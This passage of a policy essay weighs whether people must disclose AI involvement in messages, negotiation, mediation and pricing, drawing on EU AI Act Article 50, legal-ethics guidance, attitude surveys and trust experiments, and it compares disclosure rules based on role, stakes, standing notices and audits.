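None of these laws covers the apology, the designer who types her program's decisions, or prices that AI sets without personal data, such as those at two petrol stations whose programs have stopped undercutting each other. Competition law may apply to these prices, but drivers have no right to know about the software.

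### Rules for lawyers, arbitrators and mediators

Some professionals have extra duties, but these mostly protect their own clients. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, advises lawyers to tell a client about AI use if the client asks, or if the AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case. It gives the opposing party no similar right. A lawyer might therefore have to tell a client that AI helped decide on a settlement offer, but could send the offer to the other side without mentioning it.

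An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, imposes a decision on the parties. In a 2025 guideline, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators tells arbitrators not to hand over their decisions to AI and encourages them to consult the parties before using it. The Model Standards of Conduct for mediators, which three American organisations adopted in 2005, predate language models. But under them, the parties should make informed choices about the process as well as the outcome, and it is hard to see how they could without knowing that their mediator was an AI.

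In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act already requires an AI mediator that writes to the parties to identify itself. A human mediator who reviews and sends an AI's drafts does not have to mention the AI. The Act also treats some AI used to resolve disputes as high-risk, particularly when it helps apply the law to the facts. People who use such systems to make, or help make, decisions about others will have to inform those affected. The July amendment postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

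### What people find acceptable

People generally prefer AI use to be open, but how strongly depends on whether anyone points out the alternative. Purcell and colleagues asked representative samples in two countries about tools that alter people's text, voice or appearance on video. In the UK, 477 people rated both open and secret use of each tool from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5 (very acceptable). Open use averaged 3.41 and secret use 2.72.

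In the US, 765 people each saw only one kind of tool, either one that announced its use or one that did not. They rated the open tools 56.9 and the secret ones 53.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 3% of the scale, compared with 17% of the scale used in the UK.

Differences between the countries may explain part of this, but the American participants also had nothing to compare their tool with, and many may not have thought about secrecy at all. The British answers are probably the better guide for lawmakers, because any Americans who didn't notice the secrecy hadn't accepted it.

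The US participants also found other people's use slightly more acceptable than their own (57.6 against 52.9), and thought it much more likely (71 against 40). When they rated a tool 10 points more acceptable, they typically rated themselves 7.8 points more likely to use it, but others only 3.4 points more likely.

Purcell and colleagues conclude that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly. They worry that this belief could be self-fulfilling, which might happen if people hid their own AI use because they assumed everyone else did. The link may also be weaker for other people simply because nobody knows what strangers find acceptable. A disclosure rule could still help by showing people that others are more open than they assumed.

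### The case for disclosure

The main argument for disclosure is that whoever uses AI has to tell people, because AI involvement affects their decisions and they can't detect it for themselves. Its other premise is that people can't properly consent to something if they lack important information that they can't discover.

There is strong evidence that people usually can't detect hidden AI mediation. Most do little better than chance, and even expert readers can use their skill only if they think to look. The claim is weaker for long texts, where good software can help, but a client can't use that software to find out whether a program chose a designer's fee.

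There is also good evidence that AI involvement affects decisions. People think less of a friend whose email came from a chatbot, and cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine. But people don't have a right to know every fact that would affect their decisions. A buyer might offer less for a house if they knew the sellers were divorcing and needed the money, yet few people think the sellers have to mention it. Some reactions to AI may also be prejudice. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, people offered less to players labelled "AI", even though all the players were human.

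The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that AI changes something the other person has a legitimate interest in. It arguably does in the case of the apology, because the younger brother will take the email partly as evidence that his brother has thought about the quarrel and worked out what to say, and using the chatbot weakens that evidence. Parties to a dispute have a similar interest in knowing whether their mediator is a person who can answer for the proposals. A shopper buying eggs has good reason to care whether other shoppers are paying less, but little reason to care whether a manager or a program set the price at $3.99.

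The claim about consent also needs limits. People sign letters that their lawyers wrote, send cards with printed verses and hire agents to haggle for them, and few would call this deception. Recipients know that such help is common and can allow for it. AI help with writing may eventually work the same way, and silence about it would then mislead nobody. But this would require people to take AI help into account when they read a message, not just know that it is common. Zhu and Molnar's participants did not take it into account.

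With these limits, the argument is weakest against an AI that corrects a spelling mistake and strongest against one that poses as a person, because the other side is then wrong about whom they are dealing with.

### The case against labelling everything

Disclosure can leave both sides worse off. The bot in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment got more cooperation when people thought it was human, and an AI mediator might likewise settle more disputes if it passed as human. But without disclosure, the people who risk being deceived can't weigh that risk against the benefit. If they later learned that the mediator was an AI, they might also reject a settlement they would otherwise have kept.

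A second objection is that labels penalise honest people. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins gave 547 people a short text in favour of remote work, sent by someone called JT as either a work email or a social media post. Participants then learned who had written it and rated how trustworthy JT seemed from 1 to 7.

| Who wrote the text | Work email | Social media post |
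|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with help from AI | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Participants also rated the importance of disclosing AI help with writing at 5.40 out of 7. When asked how a disclosure would affect their own view of a text, they answered 4.17 on average, where 4 means no effect. That prediction was about right for work emails, where AI help made no clear difference to trust, but wrong for social media posts, where it lowered trust by 0.79 points.

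Sahebi and colleagues call this a "disclosure paradox", because people think disclosure is important and then penalise it. Readers can consistently do both, since they may want to know about AI precisely because it would change their opinion. The problem is that writers lose by disclosing, and Sahebi and colleagues warn that this gives them a reason to keep quiet.

The experiment may also overstate how much an honest writer would lose. The researchers revealed the AI use, so JT could not gain credit for admitting it. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party reduces trust more than an admission does. But a rule that most people ignore would make matters worse for those who obey it, because they would lose trust and their competitors would not.

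The third objection is that a label loses its meaning when it appears on everything. Suppose that AI touches 90 messages out of 100, mostly to correct spelling or suggest a word, and writes 10 of them from scratch. If all 90 carry the same label, a reader who sees it can work out that the chance of a fully AI-written message is

10 / 90 ≈ 11%

Without any label, the chance was already 10%. A label only on the 10 fully AI-written messages would tell the reader far more.

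People also stop noticing labels they see all the time. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and recommends fitting notices to the context. It considers a single prominent notice enough in most cases, with reminders in riskier cases such as legal advice, complaints handling and AI companions. Even labels in plain view may have little effect, as Salvi and colleagues' experiment with "Sponsored" labels showed.

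Labeling every use of AI could also reveal private matters. Someone who relies on AI because they have dyslexia or are writing in their third language would have to disclose that help in every message. The EU's exceptions for translation and assistive tools avoid much of this problem, and any wider rule would need similar ones.

### Rules that could work

These objections count against labelling everything, but they leave room for narrower rules. A rule also has to work when the people it protects don't notice violations. In the EU, anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach of Article 50, but people are unlikely to complain about an AI they took for a person.

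**Disclosure by role** would depend on who makes the decisions and whom the AI serves. A spelling checker makes no decisions and serves the writer, so it would need no disclosure. A program that chooses a negotiator's offers would need disclosure even if a person typed the offers, which would close the gap in the designer's case. A shopping assistant that serves an advertiser would also need disclosure. Salvi and colleagues' experiment gives the best support for asking whom the AI serves, because their shoppers knew they were talking to an AI but not that it was working for someone else.

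Most of the burden would fall on businesses that use agents, mediators and sales assistants, and on people who delegate their bargaining. Inspectors could enforce the rule by posing as customers, asking an agent what it is and whom it represents, and comparing the answers with the company's records. They wouldn't have to recognise AI from its style. The designer would be harder to catch, because the only record of her program's decisions might be on her own computer or with the software's supplier.

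**Disclosure by stakes** would require disclosure of any AI use that affects something important, such as a job, a home or a legal claim. One reason for such a rule is that people don't seem to become more suspicious when more depends on a message, but the evidence, from the job application in Zhu and Molnar's study, is weak. The rule would burden people already in a weak position, such as job applicants who disclosed their AI use and lost out to competitors who lied.

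High-stakes dealings often involve signed documents, which would help with enforcement. An applicant could sign a statement about AI use, and an employer who later discovered a lie could dismiss them. The penalty has to be large if discovery is rare. If hiding AI is worth G to someone and the chance of discovery is p, a penalty F makes hiding a bad choice only when

F > G / p

For a gain of £100 and a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed £5,000. A court might reasonably impose that for a false statement in a house sale, but it would be absurd for a cover letter improved by a chatbot. Stakes and privacy can also conflict. The brothers are deciding by email how to divide the proceeds of a house, so this rule would cover a family quarrel that the role rule mostly does not.

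**A standing notice** would tell people once that someone's messages may involve AI, for instance in an email signature or when two separated parents agree on how to communicate. It works much like the reminder in Zhu and Molnar's experiment. The reminder lowered Alex's rating by 0.30, while certainty about the chatbot lowered it by 1.37. A notice costs less per message than a specific label, but it applies to every message. If labels on some messages do not affect the others, the notice is cheaper for anyone who has AI write more than this share of their messages:

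0.30 / 1.37 ≈ 22%

A standing notice would also reduce the credit given to messages that the sender wrote alone. If a whole company used one notice, employees who never used AI would lose credit as well. An inspector could easily check compliance by looking for the notice, but a notice that AI "may" have been used tells the reader little about any one message. For systems that talk to people directly, the European Commission does not accept a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI", or a disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions. A standing notice is therefore better suited to people who write with AI's help, for whom Article 50 usually requires no visible disclosure.

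**Disclosure to an auditor** would give the records to someone who can analyse them, but the other party would remain uninformed. It works well for prices, because price screens and comparisons between shoppers can reveal patterns that no shopper could see alone. Notices that an algorithm set the price would soon appear in every shop, so shoppers would learn little from them. An auditor could find out whether customers were paying different prices, or whether two sellers' programs punished price cuts. The auditor could also check whether an AI mediator's settlements favoured one side.

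Auditing avoids the penalty for disclosure, since the other party never sees a label. Companies would have to keep records and pay for the checks, and their customers would have to trust an auditor with data about them. A regulator could enforce the rule by demanding the logs, running the programs in simulated markets and comparing the results with actual prices. A company could falsify its records, but they would have to match the prices customers had paid. The main weakness of auditing is that it doesn't give anyone the chance to refuse. It can protect shoppers from unfair prices, but it doesn't answer the argument from consent, so it would be a poor substitute for telling people that their mediator is an AI.

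None of these rules fits the apology well. An auditor has no place in a family's correspondence, and no authority could reasonably check whether the elder brother had disclosed using a chatbot. A social norm against lying about AI use when asked could still cover part of the problem. The EU already expects this of AI agents, and people would not have to label every message. But the norm would protect only those who ask, and the younger brother had no reason to ask because he found the email warm and fair.
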